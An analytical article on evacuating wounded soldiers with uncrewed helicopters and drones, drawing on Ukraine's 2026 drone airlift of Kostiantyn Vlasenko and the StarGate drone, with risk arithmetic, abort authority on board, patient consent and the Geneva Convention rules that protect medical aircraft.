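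The rescue also extended the vessel's role in a hurry. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told AFP that it was a "surprise", because the Navy uses these vessels for surveillance and does not necessarily equip them for search and rescue. The choice looks right, since the alternative was to leave two people in the sea. But one success does not amount to an approval, and a unit that wants to plan on such rescues should first work out how survivors will board, how to deal with their exposure to cold, and what happens if the link is lost while they are on deck.

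### The case for leaving the crew behind

The main argument for optionally manned helicopters, as given by FlightGlobal, is that commanders could send a resupply or casualty flight into conditions too dangerous for a crewed aircraft. For troop flights, the reduction in lives at risk depends heavily on how many people are aboard.

A Black Hawk with a crew of four might fly out with no passengers and bring back a squad of eight. If each person on each leg counts as one exposure, the crew accounts for eight exposures and the squad for another eight. Removing the crew cuts the total from 16 to eight. If both legs are equally dangerous, the unmanned flight has fewer expected deaths as long as the aircraft is lost less than twice as often. For a single downed airman, the count falls from nine to one, so the unmanned aircraft could be lost up to nine times as often before it did worse.

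Those totals don't show that risk moves from the aircrew to the passengers. If the unmanned helicopter is lost exactly twice as often, the expected number of deaths stays the same, but each soldier in the squad faces double the risk and the aircrew faces none. A soldier who wasn't told this has a fair complaint. Removing the crew doesn't protect the passengers, because a missile that would have hit the crewed helicopter will hit the unmanned one too.

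"More flights accepted" is also a mixed benefit, because a commander who would never risk a crew for a marginal insertion may order it when no crew has to go. If he orders twice as many squad flights at the same loss rate, the expected deaths return to their old level. That can be worthwhile if the extra missions matter. He should base the decision on the danger to the squad, which is easy to overlook when no aircrew are at risk.

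The crew also does work that the exposure count does not include. On a Black Hawk the crew chiefs can fire machine guns from the doors while troops board, so an unmanned extraction may need an armed escort that a crewed one could do without. Pilots approaching under fire weigh muzzle flashes, the tone of a voice on the radio and the chance that the next field is worse. The landing software tested with US Marines rejected ground where its safety pilot thought he could land. This was a nuisance on a flight carrying water, but a similar rejection could be fatal to a squad awaiting extraction with the enemy closing in.

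Pilots improvise too. Where a ridge is too narrow or steep for a landing, a skilled crew can rest one wheel on the rock and hold the helicopter level while soldiers climb in. Software that requires ten metres of nearly flat ground will reject the ridge. Engineers could program this manoeuvre, but someone has to think of it first, and the next emergency may need a different one.

Of the crew's jobs, helping passengers is the easiest to replace. One trained soldier could ride in the cabin to direct boarding, check belts, use the fire extinguisher and get people out after a crash. In the extraction above, the soldier would add two exposures, for a total of ten, still well below 16. For a squad, that seems better than leaving the crew station empty.

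The case for an unmanned flight is strongest when one or two people need rescue and no crew could reasonably go. It is weak for a routine mission to insert a squad, which can usually wait for a crewed helicopter or walk.

### Who on board may order an abort

On a crewed helicopter, the pilot in command can abandon a landing whatever the rank of the passengers. Without a pilot, nobody in the cabin has that authority. Airworthiness codes cover the aircraft's design, and NATO's 2019 code expressly leaves crew training and the type of operation to other approvals. The passenger approval or the unit's orders should therefore specify, by job, one person on board who can abandon a landing. Otherwise, the senior officer in the cabin will probably assume they have that authority.

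The trained cabin soldier is better placed to use the abort control than the squad leader, who will be studying the ground and preparing to lead his men out. The cabin soldier needs a headset, a view outside and a guarded control with a more specific label than "abort".

| Order | Who on board may give it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take off | Anyone | Until the aircraft leaves the ground |
| Break off the landing | The cabin soldier, or the squad leader if he is hurt | Until climbing becomes more dangerous than landing |
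| Fly to another site | The same person, from a list stored before take-off | Sites within reach on the remaining fuel |
| Land as soon as possible | The same person, for fire, smoke or a similar emergency | The software picks the spot |

A needless abort does little harm on a water delivery, but with troops on board it means a second approach past an enemy who now knows where the helicopter is going. This is a good reason to restrict who can order an abort in flight, although every passenger should be able to shout a warning to the person who holds the abort control.

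A helicopter needs a minimum height to break off a landing because it keeps sinking until extra thrust stops its descent. If it is sinking at 3 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and enough spare thrust to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared, it drops another 7.5 metres. With half that spare thrust, as it might have on a high ridge with a full cabin, it drops 12 metres. Below the height it needs, the software should finish the landing and signal to the cabin that it has refused the order to break off. A simple light would be enough, but some signal is needed because a soldier who presses the button and gets no response will press it again or try to jump.

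The supervisor and the soldier in the cabin may disagree about whether to land. If either orders the aircraft to break off the landing while there is still time, it should climb, because each may see a threat that the other cannot. The supervisor can then choose the next site, since she has a wider view of the situation. If the link is down, the soldier chooses from his stored list of sites, which he needs to have seen on a map before boarding.

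## Evacuating a wounded person without a crew

A wounded soldier may be unable to press an abort button or tell anyone that he is getting worse. Before he flies without a crew, other people have to decide whether he can survive the trip, how to secure him to the aircraft and who will meet him. Most trials have avoided these questions by using mannequins. In Lockheed Martin's 2015 demonstration with the K-MAX, a ground robot inspected the scene, and the helicopter then carried off a mannequin strapped to a seat on its side. Jalopnik mentions a similar US Army test with a dummy in May 2026. Such tests can show whether the straps hold, but not what happens if a patient bleeds, panics or stops breathing during the flight.

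The airlift that Ukraine announced on 19 October 2026 carried Kostiantyn Vlasenko, a 49-year-old infantryman in the 30th Separate Mechanised Brigade who had been at the front near Kupiansk for 491 days and had lost parts of both legs. The fullest account, published by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka and relayed in Інше ТВ's *В Україні вперше коптером Heavy Shot евакуювали воїна, який провів 491 день* (2026), dates the flight to 4 October. Nearly all the details come from soldiers who took part or from Gurzuf Defence, the company that makes the aircraft. Таралеж's *Украински войник оцелява месеци сам на фронта, след като ампутира крака си*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters interviews, says that the military and drone footage support Vlasenko's story, but that Reuters could not verify every detail.

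The defence publication Janes called Vlasenko's flight the first documented case, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier* (2026). That wording is safer than "world first" because in 2023 B1TV's *Ucraina își evacuează soldații răniți cu drona* relayed a press claim that Ukraine was already moving its wounded with drones that could carry 180 kilograms, though nobody knew how often or where.

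### Ruling out the other routes

Vlasenko's commanders tried to reach him by ground before they turned to the air. 24 часа's *За първи път евакуираха ранен с дрон*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that two soldiers died on their way to relieve him and his comrade in autumn 2025, and two more died trying to recover the bodies of the first two. In February 2026 a Russian drone killed the comrade and wounded Vlasenko in both legs. His position was across the Oskil river, in a mined area under constant aerial surveillance.

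The brigade then tried ground robots, which Ukrainian units already use to fetch the wounded. Reuters reports that Russian drones destroyed two robots on their way to the wounded man. Інше ТВ and Гамалій (2026), in *Врятувати рядового Власенка*, mention only one. Either way, the commanders resorted to carrying him under a drone only after a less unusual method had failed.

Ground robots are slow. *AP gets exclusive look at 'StarGate,' Ukraine's first aerial drone*, an Associated Press report on a newer rescue drone, quotes a Ukrainian commander who says ground robots usually take two to three hours to reach a position. But a ground robot can carry armour and, unlike an aircraft, does not fall if it breaks down. *64 km route, mission duration* describes a robot that hit a mine, was attacked with a dropped munition and drove 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. The casualty had waited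 33 days, and six earlier attempts to evacuate him had failed. The robot's armoured capsule protected him, and he reached medics after five hours and 58 minutes.

Results vary widely from mission to mission. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) records another 64-kilometre rescue, which took even more attempts. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) describes one robot that brought back three men at once, through rain and fog that hid it but forced its operators to steer by coordinates alone. Cherevko's *Zmii-500 ground drone of Khartiia Brigade rescues wounded soldier* (2025) describes a robot that delivered food, water and fuel, then carried a man with a leg wound back along the same route, 34 kilometres in all. Because these are individual missions that units chose to publicise, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

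Ground robots can also leave wounded people stranded. According to the website of the President of Ukraine, a Russian drone disabled a robot sent to evacuate two wounded men as they were about to leave. Their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, then drove in and brought them out. Drone footage obtained by Reuters shows his truck reversing towards the wrecked robot, where one of the men lay helpless. Polskyi could still rescue them because they were alive on the ground, whereas they probably would not have survived an aircraft crash from 70 metres.

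The difficulty of loading a wounded person can also rule out using a robot. A soldier with the call sign Napalm, who helped prepare Vlasenko's aircraft, told NV in *«В таких операциях многое зависит от везения»* that a badly wounded man can almost never climb onto a platform half a metre high. He had seen an exhausted soldier fail to drag a comrade onto one.

### Assessing the casualty

Vlasenko had been injured nearly eight months before the flight. He was conscious, could use his hands and had kept in touch by radio. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine's military debuts aerial rescue drones hoping to cut evacuation times* (2026) reports that the first two men carried by StarGate, the newer rescue drone, had severe limb injuries. These men were among the patients most likely to manage without an attendant, because a tourniquet can stop bleeding from a limb and a conscious man can keep his own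 airway open.

The patients who most need fast evacuation are often the least suited to flying alone. In the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, a medic explains that wounds to the head, chest, torso and groin are often the deadliest because no tourniquet works there. A patient with such a wound may need surgery within the hour, but may also need hands-on care until then.

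| Problem in flight | What an attendant could do | What the ground team can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Tighten a tourniquet, press on the wound, give blood | Check every dressing just before take-off and show a conscious patient how to tighten his own tourniquet |
| Blocked airway | Turn the patient, clear vomit, insert a tube | Secure the airway and lay him so that fluid drains out of his mouth |
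| Cold | Add blankets, warm the fluids he receives | Dry and insulate him, and choose a closed cabin |
| Vibration and jolts | Support a fracture, give more pain relief | Splint, pad and strap him |
| Sudden decline | Notice it and treat it | Attach a sensor that alerts the supervisor and the surgeons |

Bleeding or a blocked airway can kill a wounded person during even a short flight. Someone bleeding at 100 millilitres a minute loses 1.5 litres in 15 minutes, about 30 per cent of an adult's blood. A blocked airway can cause brain damage in around five minutes. A sensor would detect both problems, but the supervisor could only choose a nearer landing site, which helps if a medic is waiting there.

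Cold makes bleeding worse because chilled blood clots poorly. At 60 kilometres an hour, air at freezing point feels like about −9°C on bare skin, and a casualty carried in a harness is fully exposed to it. In the mountains, altitude adds a danger that was absent from the Ukrainian flights. If a casualty with air trapped in his chest is flown from 3,000 metres over a pass at 5,000, the drop in pressure makes the trapped air expand by about 30 per cent and squeeze his lungs. A longer route through the valley may be safer for him.

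Vibration is harder to judge because so few patients have flown this way. Task & Purpose's *Army medics were moving blood to the frontlines with drones* (2025) describes a US exercise in Lithuania in which drones delivered simulated blood in four minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a field ambulance. A brigade surgeon called the effect of drone movement on blood about the best test available before human trials. Because the blood was simulated, however, the exercise could not show how vibration affects living cells, let alone a broken spine.

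That exercise also suggests bringing treatment to the patient instead of moving him. According to the same report, US military researchers attribute 66 to 80 per cent of deaths to blood loss. If a patient is too unstable to fly alone but has a medic with him, the drone may do more good by bringing blood so that he can stay there for a few hours. *PC22 experiments with new medical technology for the battlefield* (Aerotech News, 2022) describes an American drone that carried a refrigerator for whole blood for this purpose in a 2022 exercise. Vlasenko's comrades dropped him antibiotics, painkillers and antiseptic for months (*Defence Forces carried out world's first aerial evacuation from front line*).

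### Choosing the aircraft and the route

Delivering water to a post and flying home empty does not test whether an aircraft can take off from the post with a load. In a casualty evacuation, the aircraft carries its load on the return flight, so the hardest take-off is from the post, often with a half-used battery. For the ridge post described earlier, the planner has to check lift at the pad's altitude rather than the depot's.

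Reported payloads for Gurzuf Defence's Ayudag-6 differ enough to matter when it carries a person. Ukrainian accounts give a maximum lift of 130 or 135 kilograms, while Kyiv Independent reports a payload of 70 to 90 kilograms and a range of up to 25 kilometres for the 98-kilogram aircraft. The larger figures are probably what it can get off the ground, and the smaller ones what it can carry for a useful distance. Vlasenko's officers put the evacuated soldier's weight at about 70 kilograms after his time at the front, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine rescues wounded soldier using drone in daring 'world's first' UAV evacuation* gives 80. A healthy soldier in body armour could easily weigh more than 100 kilograms, so this flight is weak evidence that the same drone could rescue one.

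Reports conflict on whether the aircraft was a bomber, and Інше ТВ gives a likely explanation. The brigade's standard Heavy Shot drones were bombers and could not do the job, so the planners turned to the Ayudag-6, a newer and heavier model that Gurzuf had designed mainly for logistics. Gurzuf's engineers had given it enough thrust to lift a person, and the company's lead developer was the first to go up on a test aircraft. Napalm, however, told NV that Gurzuf said the drone could not be used for this task, but the soldiers thought it would work. Anyone reviewing the approval should want a written record of that objection and of what changed the company's mind.

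The escort was as important as the aircraft. Gurzuf's spokesman, Roman Tsymbaliuk, said that the Russians actively hunt these drones, according to enikos.gr's *Ιστορική πρωτιά*. A heavy drone with a man underneath is large and slow, and the planners expected Russian interceptors to find it at once if it flew alone. They studied when enemy drones were least active and chose the half-light before sunrise. Vampire bombers flew into neighbouring sectors as decoys, and the Russians shot one down. A small drone followed the Ayudag-6 to give its operators an outside view, and another stood ready to ram attackers. The Ayudag-6 returned by a different route while artillery fired at Russian drone launch sites. Reconnaissance teams and ground-robot crews waited near the emergency landing sites.

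Arranging this support took far longer than the flight itself. About six months passed between the idea and the mission, including two months of detailed planning and a final week of preparation. The armed escort also affects whether the flight could claim legal protection as a medical aircraft. For an approver, the mission's record shows how the whole operation performed, and a lone drone on the same route would face a different risk.

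#### StarGate and the Merlin Caravan

The Ukrainian company SkyFall designed StarGate from the start to carry casualties, after the commander of the 475th Separate Assault Regiment asked for such an aircraft. It has six rotors and an enclosed capsule around a stretcher. SkyFall says it can carry 150 kilograms, cruises at 65 kilometres an hour and costs at least $50,000. Associated Press reports a one-way range of 15 kilometres, while AFP, in The Straits Times' *In the 'kill zone', Ukraine bets on flying evacuation drones*, reports 30, which may be the round-trip distance.

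SkyFall says that StarGate can keep flying after losing one of its arms, but it has published no data on how well the drone withstands combat damage. The drone has carried people. Mediafax's *Ucraina a prezentat o dronă „ambulanță zburătoare” care poate evacua răniții* describes a demonstration in which a company representative climbed out of the capsule after landing. The regiment announced its first two evacuations in late October 2026, and AFP counted three missions in a November report. Press reports call one patient "Izyum" and another "Yevgen", but they may be the same man, since both had waited two days with a badly injured foot. Adding up the interviews could therefore count one patient twice.

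US Africa Command is interested in much longer flights. *Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the command awarded Merlin Labs $500,000 for a demonstration in Morocco. Software called Merlin Pilot is to fly a Cessna Grand Caravan, a single-engined aeroplane, to a rough landing site, wait while people load a simulated patient, and fly back without relying on a remote ground station. If the aircraft loses its link, it is supposed to continue along its authorised plan. As of 11 November 2026, the flight had not taken place. Because the patient will be simulated, even a perfect flight will show only that the aircraft can make the trip. Merlin Pilot can also fly with pilots aboard, so an approver who later reads of a success should check whether there were pilots in the cockpit.

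The Caravan's cabin deals with several of the medical problems. Soldiers can load a stretcher at ground level with no rotor wash, and Merlin plans to fit oxygen, electrical power and mounts for monitors. The aircraft needs somewhere to land and take off, so it could not reach Vlasenko or the ridge. Merlin also proposes a larger aircraft with room for an attendant. An aircraft without pilots can still carry a medic, and where there is space and the threat is low, this seems better than trying to replace the medic with sensors.

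### Securing the person

The day before the flight, a drone dropped Vlasenko commercial climbing equipment and a phone with a video showing how to use it. IBTimes UK reports that one aircraft delivered the harness and a second arrived with the winch. New Atlas' *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* reports that the Ayudag-6 did both. It also places Vlasenko and the pilots in the 92nd Brigade, which conflicts with the brigades' own statements. The 92nd helped equip the drone, but Vlasenko and the operator both belonged to the 30th.

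Vlasenko clipped himself to the winch in a half-sitting position. If he had fastened a clip wrongly or fainted, he could have fallen. The team sent the video early enough for him to study it, and the operator could check his position through a camera on the aircraft. Napalm told NV that a training flight took place three or four days before the mission, and that the harness was still experimental and was what most needed improvement.

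Nobody had sent Vlasenko goggles, so rotor downwash and wind blew into his eyes during the real flight, a problem that the tests with dead weight had not revealed. This only caused him discomfort, but a man who could not see his clips while boarding might have been in danger. Before approving another flight, a unit could put a healthy volunteer in the harness close to the ground with the rotors running and ask him to fasten everything by touch.

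A half-sitting harness suits a conscious patient with leg wounds. It is a poor choice for someone with a spinal injury and dangerous for anyone who may pass out, because a limp body can slip and a person who hangs motionless can lose blood flow to the brain. StarGate's lidded stretcher is better for both kinds of patient, but nobody can reach a patient who vomits under the lid.

### The flight itself

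A mortar-section commander with the call sign Chornyi flew Vlasenko's aircraft by remote control. He had trained on the Ayudag-6 for only a week, though he had flown ordinary Heavy Shots before. He could talk to Vlasenko through a microphone on board. The aircraft used a Starlink satellite link, and the crew reported no interference with its controls. Accounts put its height at 70 or 100 metres, and a fall from either would probably be fatal.

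The best-known figures, 62 kilometres and one hour, 14 minutes and 36 seconds, come from Gurzuf Defence. CBS News' *Ukraine's military evacuates wounded soldier with aerial drone in apparent world-first* attributes nearly the same numbers to the 92nd Brigade, but the brigade and Gurzuf Defence worked on the mission together, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The headline of ТСН's *Це був останній шанс* gives 62 kilometres as the distance Vlasenko himself flew, which is almost certainly wrong.

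| Source | Distance Vlasenko travelled by air |
|---|---|
| Reuters, from officers | About 15 km, in 15 minutes |
| Oboronka | 16 km |
| Vlasenko's own estimate | 16–18 km |
| Czech and other press reports | 18 km or slightly more |

Главком's *«Над водою дуже переживав»* gives Vlasenko's estimate, and iDNES.cz's *Mrzl, tupým nožem si amputoval nohu. Ukrajinec popsal zázračnou evakuaci dronem* reports that he travelled 18 kilometres and the aircraft 62. The aircraft flew from its base to an intermediate point, where a ground team changed its batteries, then collected Vlasenko and brought him back to that point. It was given fresh batteries again before returning to base. If he travelled 15 to 18 kilometres and the outward leg was about as long, 26 to 32 kilometres remain for the flights between the base and the battery team. That fits the stated range of 25 kilometres, whereas a single 62-kilometre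 flight with a man aboard does not. An approver should therefore treat this as evidence that the aircraft can carry a light man about 16 kilometres.

StarGate is the first drone reported to have lost its link with a casualty aboard. Yevgen's pilot, call sign KVN, told AFP that Russian jamming briefly cut the connection and left the drone hovering over the battlefield. After a few seconds the software took over and flew until the link came back. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new StarGate drone can evacuate wounded soldiers from the battlefield* quotes SkyFall's spokesman describing the drone as "fully autonomous" under interference, and the company claims that it can plot its own way to a safe area after losing the link completely. Yevgen's flight supports a more modest claim, that the drone can fly itself through a brief loss of connection.

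A "safe area" for a patient must have people who can treat him. A drone that loses its control link and returns to a launch site staffed only by battery technicians has followed its lost-link rule, but it may have taken a dying man to the wrong place. The planner should enter the handover point as the destination, with other sites that have medics as alternatives, and tell the medics at each one that the patient may arrive without warning.

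### Handing over to medics

Vlasenko's flight ended at the battery team's position. Soldiers unclipped him and laid him on mattresses in a camouflaged ground robot, which they used because a car might have revealed the site. The robot drove him eight kilometres across country. At the ten kilometres an hour that AFP gives for such robots, this took about 48 minutes, roughly three times as long as the flight. A car then took him to a stabilisation point, where surgeons gave him emergency care. Doctors later needed several days to stabilise him before they could operate.

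This was a casualty evacuation by the definitions used here, because the drone was borrowed and no medic was on board, though some press reports call it a medical evacuation. The 475th Regiment may get closer to medical evacuation. Its commander told the Los Angeles Times that he plans a separate medical aviation unit within the regiment's medical company that would specialise in moving the wounded by air.

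A medic on a helicopter can also tell the surgeon when the tourniquet was tightened, which drugs the patient has had and whether he was awake ten minutes ago. Without a medic on board, the sending unit has to write this on a card attached to the patient and repeat it by radio. In the 2022 American exercise, a sensor on the patient sent his condition to the treatment facility, which could also read the treatments that medics entered on a device. Such a system would be even more useful on a flight without an attendant, but the patient should still carry a card in case the link fails.

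### Fly now or wait

Suppose a casualty has a 90 per cent chance of survival if the aircraft delivers him, and 60 per cent if he stays where he is. These figures are invented. Let p be the chance of losing the aircraft while he is on board, and assume that he would not survive the loss. His chance of survival by air is

0.9 × (1 − p)

This is better than 0.6 as long as p is below one third. In general, the highest acceptable chance of loss is

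p* = 1 − W/D

where D is his chance of survival if delivered and W his chance if he does not fly. D has to include anything that could go wrong medically on the way, such as a blocked airway.

| Invented casualty | D | W | Flying is better if the chance of loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb wound, bleeding stopped, evacuation by ground expected tomorrow | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 33% |
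| Internal bleeding, no other help | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Unconscious, airway at risk, medic present | 40% | 35% | 12.5% |

A casualty with internal bleeding should be flown out at a risk that would be reckless for one with a limb wound. For an unconscious casualty, speed matters less than the care of a medic, which he would lose on an uncrewed aircraft.

Only the part of the flight with the casualty aboard counts towards p. If the enemy shoots down the drone on its way to him, he is still waiting, though the attempt may have revealed his position. A battery failure on the outward flight is therefore a reason to send another aircraft, but doesn't by itself justify rejecting the method.

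W is his chance of survival under the best alternative to air evacuation, which may be better than doing nothing. A ground robot might be able to reach him, with a 10 per cent chance of a fatal loss on the way and an 85 per cent chance of survival if it delivers him. His overall chance of survival would then be 76.5 per cent, and the acceptable risk in the air would fall from one third to 15 per cent. This arithmetic supports the view of Pavlo Feldblium, a co-founder of Gurzuf. Although he has a drone to sell, he told CBS News that aerial transport is "the last resort" because the risks to a wounded person are too high. SkyFall, by contrast, hopes to build 1,000 StarGates a month by the end of 2026.

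Both figures change with time. If waiting two hours for darkness cuts the chance of loss from 30 to 10 per cent but lowers survival on delivery from 90 to 80 per cent, his overall chance of survival rises from 63 to 72 per cent, so he should wait. Yevgen's team called off two attempts before the one that succeeded, the first after spotting Russian attack drones. Longer waits also cause medical harm. Gwara Media's *Injured soldier waited for evacuation for 22 days* reports that a Kharkiv hospital links the wider danger zone to tourniquet syndrome, limb damage from a tourniquet left on too long.

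p is the hardest number to obtain. Even if the one Ayudag-6 flight and all three StarGate missions succeeded, a system that lost half its patients would have about a one-in-sixteen chance of matching that record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one third would take eight flights without a loss, and showing that it is below 5 per cent would take 59. The count would also have to include every attempt, because armies are more willing to publicise rescues than crashes. KVN wanted at least a month of experience before discussing a success rate, and Napalm said that luck matters a lot in such operations even when professionals run them.

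The case for using the ridge aircraft is stronger, because fifty safe deliveries make a loss rate above 6 per cent unlikely on that route. If the injured man is as badly off as the one in the first example, 6 per cent is far below the limit of one third, and the flight looks worthwhile even with a generous allowance for the heavier take-off. If he has a broken ankle and a helicopter is due in the morning, he should wait for it.

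The same calculation can include the risk to other people. Moving the first casualty raises his chance of survival by at most 30 percentage points, or 0.3 of a life on average. If four bearers each face a 10 per cent risk of death, the expected loss is 0.4 of a life. An unmanned flight reduces the risk to others but does not remove it, because battery crews, reconnaissance teams and robot operators may still be within reach of the enemy.

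### Consent, and the casualty who cannot give it

Vlasenko told ТСН that he had refused to let anyone come for him on foot because he did not want them to die, and that he saw the drone as his last chance. LBC's *Dramatic moment huge drone lifts wounded Ukrainian soldier from minefield* reports that Napalm called him a hero for agreeing to the drone evacuation. Yevgen's company commander asked him beforehand whether he was ready to fly, and Yevgen later said there had been no other option.

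A wounded man with no other way out can still give meaningful consent if he knows what he is agreeing to. Someone should tell him how many people the aircraft has carried, that nobody can help him in the air, what will happen if he stays, and when the next attempt could come. The timing matters because refusing the only flight is a different choice from waiting until the next night. A commander may order a healthy soldier aboard a helicopter, but a wounded man who understands the risk and refuses an experimental flight should normally be allowed to wait. The case for overruling him is stronger if his comrades have to hold an exposed position to protect him.

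An unconscious casualty cannot fasten a harness, so the method used for Vlasenko works only if a comrade is there to do it. That comrade has to work in the open under the rotors and then stay behind, and should not also have to decide alone whether to attempt the flight. The medical officer should judge whether the flight improves the casualty's chances, using whatever the comrade can report by radio. The tasking authority should decide whether to risk the aircraft and everyone supporting it.

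If the radio is dead, the unit has to rely on a rule written beforehand. The rule might let the senior medic or soldier present send an unconscious man by drone if no other transport is expected within a stated number of hours, his bleeding has stopped and his airway is secure. The unit can also ask soldiers before they deploy whether they would accept such a flight. According to Yevgen, some of his comrades are afraid of the drone, and a soldier who has refused it in advance should not be put on one just because he can't repeat his refusal.

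## Keeping medical flights legally protected

Even if a medical officer clears a casualty to fly and the casualty agrees, an enemy gunner may still shoot the drone down. The laws of war forbid attacks on medical aircraft, but carrying a casualty does not by itself make a drone a medical aircraft. Most of the conditions it must meet apply before the casualty is on board.

### What makes an aircraft medical

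The older rule is Article 36 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949. The text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs defines medical aircraft as those "exclusively employed" to remove the wounded and sick and to transport medical personnel and equipment. They must carry the red cross or red crescent, with their national colours, on their lower, upper and side surfaces.

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, is more detailed. Article 8 covers any military or civilian means of transport that a competent authority on one side controls and assigns exclusively to medical transportation. They may carry only the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical and religious personnel, and medical equipment and supplies.

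An aircraft can be assigned to medical work permanently, meaning indefinitely, or temporarily. A temporary medical aircraft must do only medical work for the whole period of its assignment. A cargo drone could therefore be a medical aircraft one day and carry mortar bombs the next. The Protocol sets no minimum period and no required form for the assignment, so a commander should put the start and end times in writing.

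The legal term "medical aircraft" doesn't follow the distinction between casualty evacuation and medical evacuation. Neither treaty requires care during the flight, so the ridge aircraft could legally be a medical aircraft even though its flight is only a casualty evacuation. An aircraft carrying a surgeon would not qualify if it also carried rifle ammunition.

Article 28 of the Protocol prohibits using a medical aircraft to seek a military advantage or to shield a military target. The aircraft may not collect or transmit intelligence, or carry equipment intended for that purpose. The only weapons allowed on board are small arms taken from the wounded and light individual weapons that medical personnel need for defence. Some military lawyers dispute the Red Cross view that medics may carry only light individual weapons, but the dispute hardly matters for a drone with no medic on board.

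### Which treaty applies, and where

By 1 April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Ukraine, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Australia are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and Israel are not parties either. A legal adviser should check the Swiss government's current list. A state that withdraws remains bound for at least a year, and until the end of any war it is then fighting.

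If only one side is a party, the Protocol does not govern relations between the two unless the other side accepts and applies it. A medical flight in a war between India and China would therefore depend on the 1949 Convention and on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Convention gives much less protection than the Protocol, because it covers a medical aircraft only on a flight that both sides have agreed to.

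| Airspace | First Geneva Convention | Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Over friendly-held land | Protection only at agreed heights, times and routes | Protection without an agreement; notice to the enemy is optional but safer within range of its air defences |
| Over the friendly side of the contact zone, or where control is unclear | The same | Fully effective only by agreement; without one the aircraft flies at its own risk, but the enemy must respect it once it has recognised it |
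| Over enemy-held land | No flights without agreement | Protection only by prior agreement, with a limited safeguard for navigational errors and emergencies |
| Over neutral land | Flights allowed with notice, under the neutral state's conditions; immunity only on agreed routes | No flights without prior agreement |

The contact zone is land where the forward troops of both sides meet, especially where they are exposed to direct fire from the ground. One flight can cross several of these areas. The ridge aircraft might start over friendly land, where the Protocol protects it without an agreement, and finish in the contact zone, where it flies at its own risk. The United States has regarded the duty to respect a recognised medical aircraft in that zone as customary law, so American forces may accept the duty even though the United States is not party to the Protocol.

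A medical aircraft that strays over enemy-held land by mistake or in an emergency has a limited safeguard. It must try to identify itself. Once the enemy recognises the aircraft, the enemy must make reasonable efforts to order it to land, or otherwise protect its own interests, and allow time to comply before attacking.

### Whether an aircraft with no crew can qualify

Neither treaty mentions unmanned aircraft. The Protocol's wording favours including them, because it covers "any means of transportation" based on the aircraft's assignment, not on who is aboard. The ICRC's *Medical aircraft*, an entry in its online casebook, uses the similarly broad phrase "any means of medical transport by air".

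One argument against giving unmanned aircraft medical status is that the 1949 Convention provides for the capture of "the crew of the aircraft" after a forced landing, which suggests that its drafters had crewed aircraft in mind. The ICRC's *Cartel aircraft*, another casebook entry, also describes a military aircraft as having a military commander and crew, but this is weak support for the argument. A commander can be on the ground, and medical status can't depend on meeting the definition of a military aircraft because the Protocol accepts civilian transports.

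A more serious objection is that medical aircraft must obey orders to land. Under the Protocol, an enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection if it is flying over land that the enemy holds or where control is unclear. The order may come by radio or through an intercepting aircraft's standard visual signals. A drone that has lost its link to its supervisor and is following a stored plan will fly on, which looks like refusal to the interceptor's pilot. Engineers could fit a radio that relays the order to the supervisor, a camera that shows her the interceptor, and a landing function that works without her. The drone must also be able to take off again, because an aircraft that passes inspection is entitled to continue without delay.

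An unmanned aircraft that can do all this should qualify under the Protocol, but the question is not settled. ICRC (2022), in a law blog post about small consumer drones, treated whether drones can be medical transports as an open question. Military doctors have argued that evacuation by drone is legally permissible if it doesn't increase the relative risk to the casualty. Their argument covers whether a force may evacuate a casualty this way, but leaves open whether the enemy must refrain from attacking the aircraft.

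The supervisor may qualify for protection too. The Protocol counts people assigned exclusively to operating medical transports as medical personnel, even if the assignment is temporary, and does not require them to be on board. But if she works in a bunker beside bomber pilots, the bunker remains a military target.

### What protects the wounded person

Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) on Wounded and Sick in Armed Forces* (1949, lagen.nu) requires all sides to respect and protect a wounded soldier "in all circumstances", whether or not the aircraft carrying him is legally protected. He must refrain from hostile acts, so a casualty who radios target positions from the air puts his protection at risk.

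Article 41 of the Protocol also forbids attacks on anyone whom the enemy recognises, or should recognise, as incapacitated by wounds, as long as he does not try to escape. An enemy might claim that a wounded man flying away is escaping, but the general duty to protect the wounded has no such exception, so this seems a weak justification for attacking him.

A wounded soldier's legal protection does not make the aircraft carrying him immune from attack. If the aircraft is a lawful target, lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must give to the wounded soldier on board, partly because the Protocol's rule on excessive harm refers to civilians. A gunner who could see that a drone carried a wounded soldier and nothing else would find it hard to argue that he was aiming only at the machine, but he would have a much better defence if all he could see was a distant drone.

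The duties towards the wounded also apply to the side that owns the drone. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires "all possible measures" to collect them, and Article 12 allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* argues that forces commonly violate the Geneva Conventions by leaving enemy wounded behind to protect their own people, and that drones change this trade-off because they can replace a team of stretcher-bearers. A commander with a spare evacuation drone therefore has a weaker excuse for leaving an enemy casualty behind.

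### Four flights

**Blood carried with ammunition.** When the ridge aircraft carries ten kilograms of chilled blood and seventy of ammunition, it is an ordinary military aircraft that the enemy may lawfully attack, however urgently the blood is needed. The wounded man waiting at the post is still protected, but the law does not guarantee that the blood will reach him. If the unit sends the blood alone, on an aircraft assigned to medical work for the whole trip, the flight can qualify for protection. This leaves seven-eighths of the lift unused, and a post short of ammunition may be unable to give up that much capacity.

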